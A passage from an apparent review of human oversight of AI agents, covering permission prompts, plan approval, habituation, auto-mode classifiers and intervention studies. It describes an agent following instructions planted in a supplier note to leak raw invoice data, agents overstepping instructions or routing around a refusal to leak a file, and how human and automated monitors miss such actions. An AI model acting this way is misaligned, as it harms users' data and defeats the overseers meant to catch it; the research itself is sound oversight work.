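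Jones and colleagues also use a shortcut that could help with a single decision. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so a program can often calculate the chance of a specific output without waiting for the model to produce it. However, the designer has to specify the output in advance, and an agent can forward the same folder with many different messages. If the agent reasons in writing before it acts, the probability also depends on what it writes.

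Grouping near-identical samples makes rare harms easier to find. If the agent could leak the file in ten ways, each with a 0.1 percent chance, finding one particular way would take about 3,000 samples, but finding any of them would take about 300. Too broad a group is dangerous, though, because a group such as "reply with an attachment" would combine sending the right invoice with sending the whole spreadsheet.

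After grouping, the manager may have very few actions left to look at. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, one phone agent proposed an average of 2.7 different actions in up to three attempts, but only 1.3 after training on correct examples. A range display for the trained agent would often show a single action, and the manager couldn't tell from it whether other actions were impossible or just rare.

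Severe but unlikely actions therefore need their own list, and the designer shouldn't rely on random samples to fill it. The company can list the actions it couldn't undo, such as sending customer data to outsiders or deleting the only copy of a file, and have a program check which of them the agent could take from its current state. Next to each, the screen should show the count from ordinary samples, such as "0 of 20", because "0 percent" would wrongly imply that the action can't happen.

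The manager shouldn't necessarily stop the agent just because an action is on this list. Stopping it over a 1 percent risk makes sense only if the harm would be more than 99 times as bad as a needless stop. Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead someone to shut down an agent that wasn't going to do anything unsafe. It is usually better to let the agent continue and have the software hold the listed action if the agent chooses it.

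### Can people predict an agent from explanations?

Supervisors might not need a separate forecast if explanations taught people to predict an agent well. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested whether explanations help, using 124 people with no background in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it attacked one of four areas at each of 14 decision points. One group saw only the game. A second also saw heat maps of the features that most affected the agent's estimates, a third saw the game with bars showing the points the agent expected from each action, and a fourth saw both kinds of explanation. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it, so an explanation could only help them predict later attacks.

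At the end, people who had seen both kinds of explanation described the agent's method significantly better than those who had seen only the game, but they did not show the same advantage in predicting its decisions. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group appeared to improve over time. At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate, apparently because the explanations were too much to take in. When the agent chose neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing.

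So a supervisor can explain well how an agent works and still not know what it will do next. This is also an imperfect test of explanations, because the bars show expected points, which are a kind of forecast. Similarly, *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports that heat maps alone helped people predict a Pac-Man agent's behavior no more than ordinary screenshots did.

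Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested five kinds of explanation for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. Thirty-two students predicted how a classifier would judge movie reviews or guess people's incomes. In one test, the students studied explained examples and then predicted the output for new ones. In the other, they saw an explained example and predicted the output for an altered version of it. The classifiers were wrong on half the examples, so the students couldn't do well just by working out the correct answer.

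Without explanations, the students were right about 63 to 71 percent of the time. LIME, a method that lists the features that pushed the classifier toward its output, raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points. Showing a similar known example raised it by almost 10 points in the test with changed inputs. These were the only significant results among 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one. Students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether the students answered correctly.

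Explanations in ordinary language have done better. In an experiment from *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The explanations made their predictions much more accurate and worked about as well as explanations written by experts. The participants started out knowing nothing about the agent's pattern of behavior, so their predictions had a lot of room to improve.

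Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked people and language models to predict a model's answer to a changed version of a yes-or-no question. Both groups predicted better after reading the model's explanation of its original answer. Of the language models making predictions, the weaker one gained about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one about 15, mostly because the stronger one already predicted well without the explanation.

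Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a larger test with 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in one or two features. Other language models made the predictions. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that an explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

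An explanation that raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent, for instance, adds 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 percent of the possible improvement. The 18 models' explanations achieved between 11 and 37 percent. But in about 5 to 15 percent of cases, the explanation led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

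Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than those written by other models, which suggests some self-knowledge. A difference in tasks may explain the apparent conflict with Blandfort and Pawar. Mayne and colleagues' models explained a decision they had just made, and the predictors applied the explanation to a nearly identical case, whereas Blandfort and Pawar's models estimated how often they would do something across many situations. The email agent's reason for attaching a file may therefore help the manager predict its reply to the next invoice request, but not how often it leaks data.

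The benefit may not carry over to other tasks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a similar test with five predictors, in which explanations from two ordinary models did not help. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confidently worded but often wrong. Such explanations could also mislead a manager who already knows the agent well.

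None of these experiments shows whether people do better with an explanation or with a forecast. The usual test, in which people predict the agent's next action, can't show this either. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the explanation in such a test can't name the next action, because that would give away the answer. But the next action may be the most useful information a supervisor could be shown.

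## Plans, logs and previews in today's agent interfaces

Some agent products already show the user the agent's next action, because the agent has to get permission before taking it. Others show a whole plan in advance, or only a record of what has happened. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, examined 22 agent systems and sorted what they found on the screens into six patterns:

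- thoughts, plans and actions, listed step by step;
- controls for interrupting the agent or taking over from it;
- a watch mode, in which the agent works on sensitive sites, such as a bank's, only under the user's direct supervision;
- rules that the user can set, for example about when the agent must ask for approval;
- a memory that the user can inspect and edit;
- a visible sandbox, meaning a closed-off environment in which the agent works.

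None of the six features shows several possible futures, but Feng and colleagues call their list a starting point. They want governments to regulate such features, much as some countries require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. They would begin with the features that improve usability least, because developers have little reason to add those voluntarily.

### What the screens show

| On the screen | Examples |
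|---|---|
| Past steps | Manus, ChatGPT agent, Browser Use, AgentGUI |
| Pending action | Claude Code in Manual mode |
| Whole plan | Claude Code and Cursor in their plan modes, Magentic-UI |
| Several possible next actions | None of these |

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried out nine agent systems and found three ways of showing past steps. Manus, a general-purpose agent, lists its steps, and the user can click one to see a screenshot from that moment. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can operate a web browser, combines its activity log with screenshots, and the user moves through them with a slider. Browser Use plays back screenshots without a log. Most of the nine systems ran the whole task and paused only when they lacked something, such as payment details.

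The log can be wrong even about what the agent has already done. When Zhou and colleagues watched eight people use these agents, the most common error was a mismatch between the action in the log and the action in the screenshot. In one case the log gave July 4 as the start date of a trip, but the agent had selected July 9, an error that someone reading only the log would have missed.

ChatGPT agent also has a watch mode and lets the user take over. Feng and colleagues warn that a user who is supposed to be watching may be distracted or complacent.

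*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a free research dashboard for people who run many agents at once. Each agent sits at a desk in a pixel-art office. The user can open an activity feed, a timeline of how long each part of the work took, a technical log, or the commands the agent ran. All four views show work the agent has already done or is doing now. Eight people answered questions about recorded runs 38 percent faster with AgentGUI than with another dashboard, but nobody in the study had to stop an agent.

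AgentGUI can also have a second language model check an agent's work and send the agent back to fix it. In a test with a small model, one such check raised the share of finished assignments from 44 to 78 percent. This check also happens after the agent has acted, so it can get an incomplete report fixed but can't undo a sent email.

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, can show either its next action or its whole plan. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the product's documentation, describes a Manual mode in which the agent stops before most file edits, commands and network use. In plan mode, it studies the code and writes a plan, and normally can't edit the code until the user approves. The user can edit the plan in a text editor. Cursor's *Plan Mode* works similarly. The agent asks clarifying questions, researches the code and writes a plan for the user to revise. In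 Magentic-UI, Microsoft's browser agent, the user and the agent can plan together, which Zhao and colleagues call co-planning.

A plan can be the last thing the user looks at before the agent finishes the work. When a user approves a plan in Claude Code, the first option is usually to continue in auto mode, where a second model, called the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. By late November 2026, most interactive sessions also started in auto mode.

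None of the products described here shows several actions the agent might take next, with or without their likelihood, though other products may. The closest equivalent is when Claude Code stops to offer the user a choice between approaches, but these are options to pick from, not forecasts of what the agent will do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that offering such a choice was the reason for 35 percent of the times Claude Code stopped on its own.

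### When a plausible plan is wrong

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people supervise an agent that writes a plan, presents it, and then turns each main step into one simulated action. The 248 participants each worked on six everyday tasks: exchanging currency, paying off a credit card, booking a TV repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

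One of the four groups could edit the plan before the agent started, another could approve, correct or replace each action, a third could do both, and the fourth could do neither. The plans for the first three tasks contained flaws and the other three were correct, but all six looked tidy and logical.

The table gives the share of runs that ended with a correct result.

| | No involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
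|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency task required two transactions, and the plan put both into one step. Because the agent could take only one action per step, it left one transaction out. Participants had learned about this rule in a tutorial, but few of them split the step. Participants who could check only the actions could not add the missing transaction, even if they noticed.

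Editing also made good plans worse. The three correct plans started with the top score of 5, and their average scores after editing ranged from 4.3 to 4.8. In the alarm task, this led to significantly fewer correct results.

Checking the actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was fine but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Some participants caught this. Across all the tasks, neither kind of involvement helped consistently. Being involved in both stages raised participants' mental load, and they felt less confident about whichever stage they were involved in.

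Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct result. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, between 79 and 97 percent trusted the flawed ones, depending on the task and the group. Across the six tasks, participants' trust matched the quality of the plan about 50 percent of the time. Someone who trusted every plan without reading it would have scored the same, since three of the six plans were correct. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

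This is slightly unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan did not always lead to a bad result. The agent paid off the credit card correctly in 78 percent of fully automatic runs, despite a flaw in the plan. Good plans that still lead to bad results are more worrying for a supervisor. Of 717 runs with a top-scoring plan, 235 went wrong. In about half of those, the agent chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, like the email agent that replies to the right customer with the wrong file.

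The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, and current agents would make far fewer of these mistakes. But people may still trust tidy plans about as much as they did then, and newer models write more convincing ones.

### Approving almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, in real use, users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to take a single action but reject 39 percent of plans. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate for single actions at 93 percent.

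Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That may be true, but rejecting a plan takes little effort. Users select "No, keep planning" and can say what to change, so they may often be making ordinary revisions rather than catching something dangerous.

A 97 percent approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless either. In the earlier example, 980 of the email agent's 1,000 actions were harmless, so a perfect manager would have approved 98 percent. To find out whether people refuse the right actions, researchers have to deliberately include some that should be refused.

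Anthropic had a research company do this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with the agent in a test environment. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The published totals are enough to work out how the two overlapped:

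| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed every command in addition to the classifier and made the same decisions, the share stopped would have risen only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal that has no consequences. Each request looks much like the last, and approving it is nearly always right. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user who reads them all spends almost three hours for each dangerous one they find, so it is not surprising that people stop reading.

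Part of the decline may have another cause. Testers who click through requests quickly also get through more of them, so those who reached the fiftieth request may have been less careful from the start.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers weren't working on projects of their own, where they would have had more to lose. The results also omit how many harmless commands the testers refused, so they cover only half of intervention quality. Anthropic reports both false alarms and misses for an earlier version of the classifier, which blocked 0.4 percent of employees' ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions.

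Many users skip some or all permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. Most of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

People who let an agent run without approvals can still interrupt it, and Anthropic found that experienced users do both more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users with about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 percent, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

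Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. The figures fit this conclusion but also have a simpler explanation. Someone who approves every action can correct the agent at the next request, so they have little need to interrupt it. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from beginners in other ways.

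Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Preventing harm is not the main reason users interrupt, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many harmful actions they stop.

### How often the agent should stop

If people pay less attention with every request, an agent that stops less often may get more attention each time it does. Zhou and colleagues worked out where an agent should stop during a long task. Seven of the eight people they first observed disliked checking the work only at the end. But checking every step was no better, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

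These people mostly looked at the final result and, if it was wrong, read through the history from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that step on. Checking earlier shortens both the search and the wait.

The main trade-off is easy to calculate if we leave out the search and the chance of repeated errors. Suppose a task has *N* steps, each step is right with probability *p*, and the agent takes *r* seconds per step. An extra check after step *k* saves, on average,

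(1 − *p*ᵏ)(*N* − *k*)*r*

seconds. The first factor is the chance that something has already gone wrong, which grows as the check moves later. The second is the number of steps the agent would otherwise carry out on top of the mistake and have to redo, which shrinks.

For online shopping, Zhou and colleagues assumed that each step was right 87.5 percent of the time and took 20 seconds. At that rate, an agent gets all ten steps of a task right only 26 percent of the time. A single extra check saves the most time after step 4, about 50 seconds on average, compared with about 23 seconds after step 1 and 14 seconds after step 9. The check is worthwhile if it takes the user less time than it saves.

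The full model also includes the time users need to check results and find errors, and it can place several checks. It works backwards from the last step, finding the best place for the next check from each point. It places checks closer together where the agent is more likely to make mistakes.

In an experiment, 48 people supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's checks and 265 seconds when people checked only at the end, a saving of 13.5 percent. The saving was about 29 percent when the agent's mistake came early and about 2 percent when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, the extra checks made the task 4.5 percent longer. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks.

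The experiment could reveal little about habituation, because six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. The model also assumes that users notice every error when they check. If they noticed only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the 50 seconds saved in the shopping example would shrink to about 7. A ten-second check would then take more time than it saved.

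These checks show steps the agent has already taken, so they help only when it can redo the step it got wrong. Zhou and colleagues count only the time people lose, and acknowledge that some errors, such as a misdirected email, do more harm than that. They recommend a compulsory check for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

Checks before irreversible actions might be infrequent. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that stopped only for irreversible actions would ask for approval about once every 125 actions. An agent that mainly sends emails would ask much more often.

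### Simulation-in-the-loop

Even when an agent asks for approval at the right time, the user still has to imagine what will happen next. In *From Control to Foresight*, He and Lim (2026) propose that the agent simulate several possible continuations and show them to the user before the user approves, an approach they call simulation-in-the-loop. In the earlier study with the six everyday tasks, He and colleagues had suggested that a simulated run might help people decide when to get involved. He and Lim argue for the idea but do not test it.

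He and Lim's main example is an agent that books flights for a trip to several cities. The agent proposes a cheap connection with a one-hour layover. A user who gets an ordinary approval request sees an acceptable price and may well agree. Simulation-in-the-loop instead shows the user four paths. The agent's choice carries a 30 percent risk of delay because the connection is so short. A later flight with a longer layover has no such risk but costs 50 dollars more. Another path uses a different airport, which the user might not have thought of.

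The figures are invented, but they show how a forecast can help a traveler who is vaguely worried about a delay decide what to do. Paying 50 dollars to remove a 30 percent risk of delay makes sense if the delay would cost the traveler more than about 167 dollars. A traveler on the way to a wedding would probably pay, while one with a free afternoon might not.

The four paths in the flight display show what would happen if the user chose each option, while the email agent's twenty rollouts predict what it will do if the manager leaves it alone. A supervisor could use both to see how often the agent sends the spreadsheet and what would happen if it sent the single invoice instead.

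He and Lim describe three choices that a designer has to make:

- **Depth** is the simulation's look-ahead. A deeper simulation can reveal a missed connection two flights later, but it also adds uncertainty and more to read.
- **Breadth** is how many futures the user sees. A single future is easy to follow but hides the alternatives, while many can overwhelm the user, especially if they barely differ.
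- **Granularity** is how detailed each future is. Actually running a piece of code in a simulator gives rich information but takes time. A language model's rough sketch is faster, but may leave out the detail that matters or make something up.

If the agent has three options at each of five steps, there are 3⁵, or 243, possible paths. No one will read them all, so software has to choose which ones to show.

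He and Lim raise three objections to their own proposal. The first is that the simulation may be unreliable, especially in open-ended tasks or when a language model predicts its own future. In the flight example, a simulation that put the risk of delay at 3 percent instead of 30 would make the user more comfortable with the wrong choice.

Many simulated futures are also trivial or nearly identical. He and Lim want the software to pick out those that reveal a real trade-off, a hidden risk or an unexpected opportunity. But it can identify a trade-off only if it has information about the user's priorities. For example, the agent that books flights can't take the wedding into account unless someone has mentioned it.

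The third objection is mental load. Comparing several futures takes effort, and He and Lim expect the simulation to add noise rather than insight if users can't work the results into their decision. Similarly, the group with the most control in *Plan-Then-Execute* took part in both stages, which was more demanding but did not reliably improve the results.

Habituation would make this worse if a preview appeared before every action. At 30 seconds per preview, a manager would need more than eight hours to review 1,000 actions. If only 8 of those were irreversible and the software previewed just those, reading the previews would take four minutes. The manager would then depend on the software to identify which actions can't be undone.

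## Experiments on approving or stopping an agent's action

He and Lim's simulated futures remain untested, but other researchers, mostly in 2026, have tested different displays with people who check, approve or stop the actions of language-model agents. Some of these displays show only what the agent has already done, as the logs in most agent products do.

### Checking a finished run

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use such logs, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants supervised Magentic-UI on three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common problem, which occurred six times, was that the agent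 could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them arrived at the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with citations, and a "specification" listing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized wrong results 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with the citations and 65 percent with the specification. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between the three. People who accepted a wrong result often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have done worst because it shows the process most clearly.

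In the third study, the researchers linked a specification to the full trace, so that clicking a requirement showed the matching step and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four results with the ordinary trace and four with the new display. Half of the results were wrong.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments, of 48 | 35 (73%) | 37 (77%) |
| Wrong results caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
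| Average time when catching one | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after missing one (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the second row are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues published. Participants caught the same number of errors with both displays. Their accuracy rose slightly with the new one only because they judged correct results more accurately. They also caught errors faster with the new display, but were more confident when they missed one.

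Green check marks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand but followed the agent's account of what it had done, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check. The vehicle displays in Western Australia had the same weakness, since they repeated the Recommender's errors. Participants could also open a browser and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

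Some participants in the second study wanted to know what else the agent could have done. One pointed out that people can check only the path the agent took, although the web offers many others.

### Watching the agent work

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had 22 people supervise Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, on websites that try to manipulate their visitors. For example, one site had already ticked a box that allowed it to share personal information, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping cart. Participants watched recordings, so they could not stop the agent itself. They could let the video run, which counted as approval, or skip the rest of the task if they disagreed. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised eight others.

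Supervision seemed to help. The text of the paper says that participants fell for fewer manipulations in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised, but its table shows an improvement in 10, a tie in 4 and a decline in 2. The agent may also deserve much of the credit. When the researchers ran Operator alone, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. A supervisor's judgment mattered most in those five:

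| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes ticked in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Trick questions | 45% | 82% |
| Forced disclosure of personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Hidden information | 20% | 33% |
| Forced registration | 40% | 25% |

Each percentage is based on only about a dozen people. Tang and colleagues also report that participants often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as not scrolling through the terms and conditions. This kept them safe even when they hadn't noticed the manipulation. But every website in the study contained a manipulation, so the figures don't measure how often such cautious supervisors would have stopped a harmless task.

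Supervisors also looked at less of the page. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when they worked alone. One participant said of the products the agent had not clicked, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunneling. Another participant wanted the agent to present its "top 3 choices" and wait for a decision. That might widen a supervisor's view again, but Tang and colleagues did not test it.

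### One consequence instead of a log

The experiment closest to the office manager's situation concerns approval requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) starts with an example in which an agent has to reconcile supplier invoices and report to an outside auditor, but the user has told it to share only the totals. The agent follows instructions planted in a supplier's note and copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. Later it asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks harmless. The request breaks the user's rule only because the file's contents came from the raw invoice rows.

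Eighty unpaid volunteers reviewed such requests on one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about unsafe requests and six about legitimate ones, for a total of 960.

| Screen | What it adds | Unsafe requests approved, of 120 | Legitimate requests approved, of 120 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | A short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16 seconds |
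| Exact action | The tool, file and recipient | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23 seconds |
| Log | The user's rule and all past steps in order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 39 seconds |
| Consequence | The same facts, arranged around the outcome | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33 seconds |

In the invoice example, the last screen shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reader must compare this with the rule, which appears at the top in the user's own words, and can open the recorded steps that the statement is based on. The statement describes what has already happened and predicts only one consequence of one action.

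Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first screen to the last. Most of that drop, 22.5 points, came before the last step, from showing the exact action, the user's rule and the history. The rule and the history were added together, so their effects can't be separated. The rule may explain much of the drop, because the participants had not written it and the first two screens did not show it. Without it, they had little reason to think that the auditor should receive only totals. An office manager who gave the instruction that morning might still remember it, and so might benefit less from seeing it on the screen.

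The last two screens contain the same facts, so they offer the cleanest comparison. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 points, after adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the trials. The 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the statement probably helps but may have no effect. It seemed to save people about five seconds per decision.

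The consequence screen made no difference when the violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, which is where a supervisor might need it most. Participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence compresses such a chain too much, and suggest drawing the chain instead.

All four screens look better than they would if harmful requests were rare, because the experiment used equal numbers of safe and unsafe requests. If the same percentages applied to the email agent's 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful, the manager would stop 9 harmful actions and about 82 harmless ones with the ordinary request. With the consequence screen, the manager would stop about 15 harmful actions and 139 harmless ones, which is about nine more harmless actions stopped for each additional harmful one. Reading its requests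 would take around nine hours, instead of four and a half for the ordinary ones. The manager would probably do worse than this in practice because of habituation.

All the consequence statements in the experiment were correct. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could cause the overreliance they want to prevent, and they propose testing this next.

They also tested whether a program could find the consequences by itself. The program tracks which files the agent built from which others and compares a pending action with the user's rule. If it had blocked everything it flagged or could not classify, it would have stopped 113 of 120 violations and 7 of 120 legitimate actions. The people who used the consequence screen refused 91 of 120 unsafe requests and 17 of 120 legitimate ones. The two tests used different cases, and the program had a complete record of every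 step, which real software may not provide. Still, a company with such a program might do better to let it block the clear violations and send the manager only the cases it can't classify, as Hossain and colleagues suggest.

### Did the intervention help?

A count of refused requests does not show what happens next. A refused agent may try the same thing another way, and an agent that makes a mistake may correct it without help. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured the effect of an intervention directly. Its supervisors were AI models, so their scores are not evidence about people, but researchers could score human supervisors the same way.

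The agents worked in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where they issued refunds, canceled orders and wrote to customers. The scoring has four steps:

1. The supervisor chooses a step in a recorded run and proposes a different action for it.
2. The software restores the exact state before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It does this five times.
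3. It repeats the procedure with the agent's original action. Canale and Soulis call this the placebo.
4. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo.

In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Several models proposed a corrected email. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo, for a score of +80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent failed all five times after that change but succeeded in three of five placebo runs, for a score of −60 points.

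As a placebo, the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, and the agents succeeded 27.7 percent of the time. Without this comparison, an intervention that did nothing would have looked useful because some restarted runs succeed by luck.

In the live version, a supervisor saw each irreversible action before it took effect and could replace one action per run. It was not told whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, stepped in during all 62 runs heading for failure and only 3 of the 25 heading for success. Despite this accuracy, its interventions raised the agents' success rate by 30.6 percentage points, the smallest gain among the five supervisors.

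The same model did much better in hindsight. When it was told that those 62 runs had failed and asked for a single correction, its answers gained 45.2 points. The difference between hindsight and live supervision was 14.5 points, with an interval from 5 to 23. The model could find the decisive mistake, but during live supervision it often acted too early and chose a weak remedy. In 81 percent of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order, instead of correcting the pending action. The agent could then repeat its mistake. In 40 percent of the runs, the model stepped in before the point it later identified as decisive.

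None of the three other models tested both ways showed a clear gap, so the result does not hold generally. Needless interventions also did almost no damage in this environment because the agents usually finished the task anyway, but interrupting a real customer's refund might do more harm.

### Risk and the value of stepping in

Forecast displays usually show what will happen if the supervisor does nothing. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, explain why this isn't enough. They define the value of an intervention as

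expected result after intervening − expected result after continuing.

A risk estimate describes only the second term, so a supervisor who sees only the risk score can't tell whether a handover would help. In the paper's example, two runs both have a risk score of 0.82. A stronger agent could rescue the first by taking over, but nobody can rescue the second, so the best choice there is to give up rather than use resources on a handover.

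The researchers checked how common this is in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They restored each situation and tried all three options: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted failure risk was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46 percent of situations and quitting in 48 percent.

More accurate risk percentages would not solve this, because a correction that turns every score of 0.90 into 0.75 still gives those situations the same score. Zhang and colleagues corrected an agent's confidence scores until they were almost perfectly accurate on average, but decisions based on those scores did not improve. When they trained the predictor on the results of interventions instead of on failures, with the same inputs and method, the average loss from choosing the wrong option fell by more than 80 percent.

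On 300 new tasks, a controller that had learned from the results of interventions handed 35 percent of runs to a stronger model, GPT-5.4, and 45 percent of all runs succeeded. A controller that reacted to failure risk handed over 48 percent of runs, and 37 percent of all runs succeeded. Handing over every run led to a 40 percent success rate. The benefit was much smaller on two sets of reasoning problems, where the only intervention was to have the same model check its own answer.

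The twenty rollouts of the email agent have the same gap. They show a leak in 15 cases if the manager does nothing, but not what would happen after each possible intervention. A designer could simulate those too, and might get something like this:

| The manager's choice | Rollouts with a leak, of 20 | Rollouts in which the customer gets only the right invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent continue | 15 | 0 |
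| Refuse the email without comment | 8 | 4 |
| Swap the spreadsheet for the invoice | 0 | 20 |
| Suspend the agent | 0 | 0 |

In this invented case, a refusal still leads to a leak in 8 of 20 rollouts, because the agent looks for another file and finds the folder. A manager who saw only the first row would know something was wrong, but might well choose the second option.

### Several paths after the fact

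*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people saw several paths that a data-analysis agent could have taken. Analysts make many defensible choices, such as which other factors to account for, and different choices can lead to opposite answers. One question was whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, the results of the nine analyses ranged from a negative to a positive effect.

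Forty-eight people with some training in statistics gave their own estimate, looked at the agent's work and then gave a new estimate. Each person saw a single analysis for one question, and either three or nine for another. The researchers measured how far people moved toward an extreme result:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (displayed result − first estimate).

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given that result a weight of 0.6. When people saw several analyses, the weight was about 0.28 lower, and they ended closer to the middle of the nine results. They also spent over two minutes longer and found the task more demanding. Showing nine analyses instead of three made little further difference, and may have made none.

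The design favored the larger displays because the single analysis was always the lowest or highest of the nine, so anyone who trusted it ended up far from the middle. People shown only a typical analysis might have ended up as close to the middle as those who saw more. The researchers also took the paths from choices that human experts had made, rather than drawing them at random from the agent's behavior, and the group of three always contained the lowest, middle and highest result.

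The experiment shows that people seldom think of alternatives unprompted. Only six of the 48 participants named a specific change to the analysis when asked what they would try next. But the analyses were already complete, so participants had no action to stop. A change in belief may lead to a better intervention, but it may not, as with Barhydt and Hansman's pilots and the harmless intruder.

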